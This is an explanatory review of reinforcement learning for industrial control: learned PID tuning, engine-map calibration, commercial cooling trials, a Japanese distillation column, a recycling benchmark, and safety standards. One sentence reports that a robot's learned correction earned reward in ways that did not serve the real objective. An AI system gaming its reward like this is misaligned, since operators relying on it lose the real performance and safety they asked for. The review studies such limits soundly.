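Many process engineers would use a neural network to meet only some of a plant's requirements and leave the rest to a conventional controller. *A practitioner's assessment of Deep Reinforcement Learning for industrial process control applications* (2023), a conference talk, predicts that learned controllers are unlikely to replace PID or model predictive control, but may help engineers tune them and advise operators when a plant is disturbed. *"Reinforcement Learning" Fuels the Rise of Adaptive Controllers* (2026), an article in the trade magazine Electronic Design, reports that a learning agent that drives the actuators directly is rarely accepted in safety-critical plants.

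### Ways to divide the work

*From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (Haghighat Damavandi, Papurello and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four roles for learning in a building's control system. Learning can set the gains of a PID controller, command the actuators, work together with model predictive control, or choose the targets that other controllers follow. Some engineers also use residual reinforcement learning, in which the network adds a small correction to a conventional controller's command. These arrangements differ in which requirements they leave to the conventional part of the system.

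| What learning supplies | What the conventional part still does | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| PID gains | Tracks the target and removes steady offsets | Bad gains can make the loop slow or unstable |
| Targets for other controllers | Reaches each target and applies local limits | A bad target can waste energy or cause a violation elsewhere |
| Guidance for model predictive control | Enforces limits within its model of the plant | The model may be wrong |
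| A correction to the command | Supplies most of the command | A large correction can override a safe command |
| The whole command | Nothing, apart from any separate safety system | Every requirement depends on the network |

A conventional structure can also help in conditions the learner has not seen. In *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes* (2024), a plain neural network tracked poorly in simulation when its target lay outside the range used in training. A policy with a built-in PID controller adjusted that controller's gains and did better than both the plain network and a PID controller with fixed gains.

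### PID tuning on a real water tank

Lawrence, Forbes and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Shallow Controllers*, tested learned tuning in a Honeywell laboratory. Water drains from a tank while a pump refills it, and the controller has to bring the water to a set level. The algorithm was a version of TD3 with ordinary critic networks, but the actor was a PID controller with four adjustable numbers, namely its three gains and a correction for windup. The reward was

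$$r_t = -\left(|e_t| + 0.1\,(\Delta u_t)^2\right),$$

where $e_t$ is the error in the level and $\Delta u_t$ the change in the command. The integral term already removes steady offsets, so the learner only had to find a good compromise between speed, overshoot and effort.

The researchers trained the controller on the real tank, without a simulator. They changed the target level about every four minutes, and performance stopped improving within 40 minutes. If tracking became too poor, the program could return to gains known to be stable. The table compares the average of three training experiments with two standard tuning methods. Total error and command variation are scaled by the size of each change. Peak sensitivity measures how close the loop is to instability, and lower values are safer.

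| Tuning method | Total error | Overshoot (%) | Settling time (s) | Command variation | Peak sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 39.3 | 6.4 | 127 | 9.4 | 1.32 |
| Skogestad's rules | 47.7 | 7.8 | 215 | 9.1 | 1.25 |
| Honeywell's Accutune III | 54.1 | 9.1 | 160 | 584 | 1.41 |

On average, the learned gains improved error, overshoot and settling time together, with little extra command variation compared with Skogestad's rules. In one of the three experiments, however, the water took longer to settle than with Accutune, which also needs only about ten minutes to tune a loop.

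The trained policy is an ordinary PID controller, so engineers can calculate its robustness. With a peak sensitivity of $M$, the feedback strength can grow by a factor of at least $M/(M-1)$ before the loop becomes unstable. The peak sensitivity was 1.32 in the researchers' fitted model of the tank, which gives a minimum factor of about 4. The TD3 controller that Agyei and colleagues trained for a chemical reactor tolerated a factor of only 1.33, though the plants are too different for a direct comparison.

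Lawrence and colleagues found that rewards based on squared error could give faster tracking, but with more overshoot and more pump movement. Although the controller's gains were learned, the engineer still had to decide which compromise to reward.

### Learned corrections to an engine map

Corrections to conventional controllers have also worked on physical robots. According to *Res-HIL* (2026), Johannink and colleagues trained a network to correct a feedback controller in a real assembly task. Kampmeier, Badalian and colleagues (2026), in *Production-Ready Automated ECU Calibration using Residual Reinforcement Learning*, applied the idea to a car's engine control unit. This unit uses a table, called a map, to look up how much air the engine should take in at each speed and fuel quantity. The researchers improved the map as follows:

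1. A PPO agent adds a small correction to the air target from the map. The control unit still operates the valves and the turbocharger.
2. The reward penalises nitrogen oxides, soot and errors in boost pressure, with a fixed weight for each.
3. After training, the researchers add the best agent's corrections to the map permanently and remove the network.
4. They repeat the process from the new map. They did this five times.

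The experiment used a real control unit and a simulated diesel engine, and training covered 295 hours of engine operation. The researchers began with a deliberately poor map, which produced 3.5 to 4 g of nitrogen oxides over a seven-minute drive. The best agent reduced this to 1.05 g. Its total reward was −570.6, less than 1% better than the −574.9 achieved by the manufacturer's calibration.

The agent emitted less nitrogen oxide than the manufacturer's calibration but more soot. In the reward, the gains on nitrogen oxides and boost pressure outweighed the soot penalty. If soot has its own legal limit, a higher total reward does not mean that the engine complies. Removing the network makes the result easier to inspect and install, but one requirement can still outweigh another, and Kampmeier and colleagues still set the weights by hand.

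The same problem appeared in *Predict the Swing, Match the Speed* (2026), a study of a robot that guides swinging pipes into place. Its learned correction earned reward in ways that did not serve the real objective, and it produced commands rough enough to make the hardware vibrate.

Adding model predictive control to a learned policy does not always improve results much. In *Improving greenhouse fruit-production control by integrating reinforcement learning* (2026), a learned policy guided a predictive controller with a short horizon. The combination scored 0.196, compared with 0.194 for the learned policy alone and −0.028 for predictive control alone. These scores come from the conditions the policy was trained on, which favours learning.

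### Cooling two commercial sites

*Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) gives a much fuller account of learning in operation. DeepMind, Google and the building-systems company Trane tested a controller on a university campus and in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. The controller ran the chiller plant, which supplies cold water for air conditioning. Every five minutes it chose settings such as water temperatures and the number of pumps, and conventional controllers applied them.

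The reward was the negative of the energy used and contained nothing else. The other requirements were limits, 59 on the settings and 24 on measured quantities such as temperature and flow. Luo and colleagues had considered penalties for violations but found it very hard to get anyone to specify their size. The controller instead worked like this:

1. It generates up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all 59 limits on settings.
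2. Ten neural networks predict the energy use of each combination over the next 15 minutes, and the highest or lowest value that each limited quantity will reach.
3. It discards any combination that might break a limit. For an upper limit $u$, it keeps only those with $\mu + \sigma \le u$, where $\mu$ is the average prediction and $\sigma$ measures how much the ten networks disagree.
4. It usually chooses the remaining combination with the lowest predicted energy use, after adding a penalty for disagreement. In 5% of cases it tries another promising combination in order to learn.

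Suppose the water must not exceed 45°F (7.2°C). A combination with a predicted peak of 44.5°F and a disagreement of 0.3°F passes. One with a predicted peak of 44.2°F and a disagreement of 1.0°F fails, because the prediction is less certain. Energy savings cannot compensate for a predicted violation, as they could in a weighted sum.

#### Results and safeguards

In each three-month trial, the learned controller and Trane's rule-based controller alternated daily. Luo and colleagues left out the first two hours after each change and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The learned controller used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. The rule-based controller was a fair baseline because engineers had tuned it while preparing the sites.

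The learned controller met the limits on measured quantities "most of the time", about as often as the rule-based one. It saved energy without a marked loss on the other requirements, which is good evidence that learning can balance them in operation, although it did not guarantee that they would always be met. The limits on settings were easier to meet because the controller could check each one before it acted.

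Writing the limits down was also difficult because building managers could recognise a bad situation but had never had to list every limit mathematically. Some limits contradicted each other and left the controller with no permitted action. Others were so tight that the rule-based controller broke them too. The team had to compare the two controllers' decisions and relax several limits with Trane's help.

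A fixed rule decided how many chillers to run. A chiller could not switch on and off more than once in two hours, but the networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, too short a time to cover the consequences of switching one off. The rule-based controller ran the plant by default, and an operator had to switch the learned one on. The rule-based controller took over again automatically if the learned one broke a limit by too much or found no acceptable settings.

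The trials took place between the warm and cool seasons, and savings were smaller in hot weather and at high demand, when the equipment had little spare capacity. The team also corrected software during the trials, so the savings cannot be attributed to one fixed version of the controller. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts the work as two field experiments, not as a lasting deployment. The survey leaves out Google's earlier data-centre cooling because it found no primary source showing that the system used reinforcement learning. Luo and colleagues write that their core algorithm resembles the one used there, but their algorithm, which predicts 15 minutes ahead and searches for the best settings, is also close to model predictive control.

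### A distillation column in Japan

The industrial automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR let a learning system run part of a distillation column for 35 days in January and February 2022 (Yokogawa, 2022). The column separates butadiene, an ingredient of synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at similar temperatures. The system had to keep the liquid at the right level and the product within specification, while using as much waste heat as possible in place of steam. PID and more advanced conventional controllers had not managed this, so operators had set two valves by hand.

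The project took 18 months. Engineers trained the system on a simulator built from the plant's design data. They then checked its decisions against past and live data and asked experienced operators whether the decisions made sense. Before the system had direct control, operators entered its recommended valve positions by hand. The plant kept its interlocks, which block dangerous operations, and its emergency shutdown equipment.

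Yokogawa reports that all the product met its standards. The plant formally adopted the system after almost a year of tests, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that it cut steam use and the related carbon dioxide emissions by 40% compared with manual control. In Yokogawa's undated customer story *"A world's first" is now routine*, plant staff say that the system keeps the level within 5% of its target and that they hope to reach 2%. They also recall that operators phoned during the first 35 days to ask whether they could stop the system, because it moved the valves in unexpected ways.

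This is the longest industrial use described here, and it involved several requirements. But the evidence comes from the supplier and its customer. They compared the system with earlier manual operation, without alternating the two as in the cooling trials, so differences in weather or production could account for part of the saving. Their accounts also differ on whether the same model stayed in use after a maintenance shutdown, which would be a sign of robustness. The 2023 announcement says it did, while the customer story says an improved version started after the shutdown in spring 2022. Both can be true only if they refer to different shutdowns.

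The result also provides little evidence about deep reinforcement learning. Judging by its name, the algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, probably uses a kernel method, which makes predictions by comparing a new situation with stored examples, rather than a deep neural network. Takamitsu Matsubara, a professor at the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed the algorithm with Yokogawa, calls the design of the reward "the key to reinforcement learning". Yokogawa's three accounts do not give the reward, so outsiders cannot tell how it balanced level, quality and steam.

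### Recent trials, including a failure

*The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) compares a learned controller with a rule-based one over 90 simulated days and three real days, on a system that produces heat and electricity and can store energy. The paper is unusually useful because it reports a disappointing result separately for each requirement. Wear is measured in hours, and a higher figure is better.

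| Measure | Simulation, rules | Simulation, learned | Real system, rules | Real system, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents/kWh) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Deviation in supply (K) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Wear (h) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
| Carbon dioxide (g/kWh) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |
| Total reward | −1839 | −1345 | −95 | −297 |

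In simulation, the learned controller had a better total reward than the rule-based controller and did better on four of the five measures, but it caused far more wear, which the total alone did not show. On the real system, it did worse on every measure except carbon dioxide, and its deviation in supply was three times as large as the rule-based controller's. Its average daily reward fell from −15 in simulation to −99 on the real system, while the rule-based controller's fell from −20 to −32. Three days are too few to judge operating costs, but the change in supply is large enough to worry an operator.

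Results were better on a wheeled loader. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a network trained without interacting with the real machine controlled its speed, while a conventional controller handled the path. When the target speed swung between forward and reverse, the network's typical error was 0.91 m/s, compared with 2.35 m/s for a PID controller. Most of the difference came from delay, which was 1.3 seconds for the network and 3.8 seconds for PID. The machine could evidently respond faster than it did under PID, so better PID tuning might have narrowed the gap.

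Two factory trials were also positive but narrow. The controller in *Intelligent Collaborative Optimization for Rubber Tyre Film Production* (2025) adjusted the width of rubber film on an operating production line without significant overshoot. *Logic-informed reinforcement learning for cross-domain optimization of large-scale cyber-physical systems* (2025) describes a learned scheduler that improved production time, energy use and the balance between two lines at once in an elevator parts factory, but the order contained only five workpieces. Together with the tokamak experiments, these trials show that learned controllers can meet several requirements on real equipment, but not how often they fail.

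### A benchmark for sequential industrial control

In many industrial processes, a decision in one stage affects the next. *Balancing Specialization and Centralization* (Maus, Atamna and Glasmachers, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind, a simulated recycling plant that first sorts mixed material into five containers and then presses it into bales. A controller has to choose the sorting mode and decide which container to press and when.

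The sorting reward depends at every step on the purity of the material. The pressing reward has two parts. One is paid at every step and grows with the amount of material in the containers. The other arrives only when a press starts, and is highest when the container holds enough for a whole number of bales. The first part alone would favour leaving the containers full, so the second has to outweigh it. A single agent in charge of both stages received the plain sum of the two rewards:

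$$R = R_{sort} + R_{press}.$$

Maus and colleagues compared this agent with two specialised agents, one for each stage. They also trained both designs with and without action masking, which stops an agent from choosing impossible actions, such as starting a press that is already busy.

Without masking, every trained agent ended with a negative total reward, and the two specialists did better than the single agent. With masking, the totals became positive, and the single agent did slightly better than the specialists. A simple rule-based controller beat all of them in both conditions. It favoured the most abundant material on the belt when sorting, and pressed the fullest container as soon as a press was free.

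Maus and colleagues discuss reward design as a major obstacle in industry, but they did not test alternative rewards or weights. Their results suggest that adding the rewards together was not the main problem here. Masking impossible actions turned failure into moderate success, even though the rewards stayed the same. If adding the rewards had badly harmed the single agent, it should still have trailed the specialists after masking, but it did not.

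This inference is weak because the comparison uses total reward. An agent could have reached a good total with pure material and badly filled bales, or the reverse. Maus and colleagues trained each agent from only one random starting point and for 100,000 steps, and they note that their rules may suit this plant unusually well. A stronger test would vary the weights on sorting and pressing and report purity and bale quality separately.

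### Results for each requirement, over many training runs

Operators need separate results for each requirement because cheap electricity does not make up for an unsafe temperature. The energy-system trial shows that reporting results this way is possible, but it is not yet standard. Haghighat Damavandi and colleagues found that claimed savings from learning controllers in buildings ranged from 5–12% of heating energy to 20–70% of energy cost. These figures cannot be ranked because they rest on different baselines and measures. They also found few studies that had deployed such controllers at full scale in real buildings with commercial equipment.

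Published results also need to include failed training runs. An engineer who trains a controller once and installs it can tolerate failures in training, as long as tests catch them. The cooling controller, however, retrained its networks every day. If one retraining in a hundred produced a bad controller, the chance of at least one bad controller in 90 days would be

$$1 - 0.99^{90} \approx 60\%.$$

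The 1% is only an illustration, because Luo and colleagues do not report a failure rate. Researchers could estimate the rate for each requirement by training repeatedly in a good simulator, but Luo and colleagues had no accurate simulator of their plants.

The lack of a simulator also rules out most falsification searches, because nobody would put an occupied building through hundreds of tests meant to make its controller fail. Song and colleagues showed how much these searches can reveal in simulation, but neither the cooling team nor Yokogawa describes running one.

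Luo and colleagues used a test that takes less work. They listed a few dozen relationships that engineers already understood, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses at low demand. They then changed one setting at a time and checked whether the networks predicted the right effect. The predictions of early networks did not respond to the settings at all. The old controller had rarely changed the settings, so the networks could predict energy use well without them, and an ordinary measure of prediction error did not reveal the fault. The team then used these checks to decide whether to install a new network. Finding unexpected mistakes still requires a search, because the checks catch only known ones.

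### Delay, model error and changing priorities

A command that is correct for the latest measurement may be wrong by the time it takes effect. A car at 30 m/s travels 15 m in half a second. Long delays are rare, so a controller may meet few or none in training. Su, Robinson and colleagues (2026), in *Fault-Tolerant Design and Multi-Objective Model Checking*, propose a switch that hands control to a conventional controller when a measurement arrives too late. Engineers choose the waiting time $t$ as follows:

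1. They describe the switch as an automaton with a clock. If the measurement arrives before the clock reaches $t$, the learned controller acts. Otherwise the conventional one does.
2. They convert the automaton into a Markov decision process, which includes the probabilities of delays and their effects.
3. A program searches for waiting times that satisfy every hard requirement. Among these, it finds the best balance of soft ones, such as comfort and energy use.

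A short waiting time protects against delay but more often gives up the learned controller's better performance. The method makes this trade-off explicit and excludes safety from it. However, the guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If long delays are more common on the road than in the model, the chosen waiting time may be too long.

Researchers are starting to test controllers with delay and noise before some experiments. *State-Space Model-Enabled Reinforcement Learning for Magnetic Configuration Control on EXL-50U* (2026) describes a tokamak controller that stayed stable in simulation with a 2-millisecond delay and realistic sensor noise, although the plasma's vertical position oscillated moderately. In *Reinforcement learning for vertical position control on the EXL-50U spherical tokamak* (2026), one policy controlled four simulated versions of the same machine without retuning.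 It tracked its target on all four but overshot by 36.8 mm on one and 6.2 mm on another. A single average would have hidden how much the overshoot depended on the version of the machine.

Researchers could measure a controller's safety margin by increasing the delay or the model error until each requirement failed, and reporting how much the controller tolerated. A few successful variations do not establish that margin. Agyei and colleagues measured such margins for their linear plants, and Lawrence and colleagues could calculate one because their policy was a PID controller. Operators would also need results from the same controller in simulation and on the plant, because the loader and the energy system had opposite outcomes and two cases are too few to tell which is typical.

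Priorities also change after installation. Kampmeier and colleagues' engine calibration took 411 hours of real time, and engineers who later wanted less soot might have to change the weights and repeat much of it. The cooling controller is more flexible because its networks predict temperatures and flows, and a separate step compares them with the limits. An operator can therefore change a limit without retraining, and the controller can apply it at its next decision. The change would still need a test, because the predictions may be less accurate near a new limit that the plant has seldom approached.

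### Hard limits and safety standards

Since penalties in a reward cannot guarantee that a controller stays within a hard limit, engineers can add a separate program that checks each command and blocks dangerous ones. This works well for limits on the commands themselves, such as a maximum valve opening. Limits on future temperatures or distances are harder to enforce, because the program also has to predict what the plant will do.

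Functional-safety standards set requirements for equipment that people rely on to prevent serious harm. Under IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, engineers have to define each safety function, such as closing a valve when the pressure is too high, and show that it fails rarely enough. The standard also covers how engineers specify, develop and test the software. For a safety function that operates continuously, even the lowest of the standard's four levels of strictness requires fewer than one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours.

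Operating experience alone could hardly show that a learned controller meets this target. If failures occur at a constant average rate and none has happened in $T$ hours, the upper 95% confidence limit on the rate is about $3/T$. Assuming the 840-hour distillation trial had no dangerous failures, its record is compatible with one every 280 hours. A full year without a dangerous failure would only raise that to 2,900 hours. Lowering the limit to one failure every 100,000 hours would take 300,000 failure-free hours, or about 34 years, and retraining the controller could make the earlier record irrelevant.

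Engineers can avoid this problem by keeping the safety function outside the learned controller, as Yokogawa and JSR did with their interlocks and emergency shutdown. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report on functional safety and AI, distinguishes this arrangement from the use of AI inside the safety function itself. Separation makes the safety case much easier to make, but it protects only against the dangers the safety system covers. For example, an emergency shutdown can prevent an accident at a distillation column, but it cannot keep the butadiene pure or reduce steam use.
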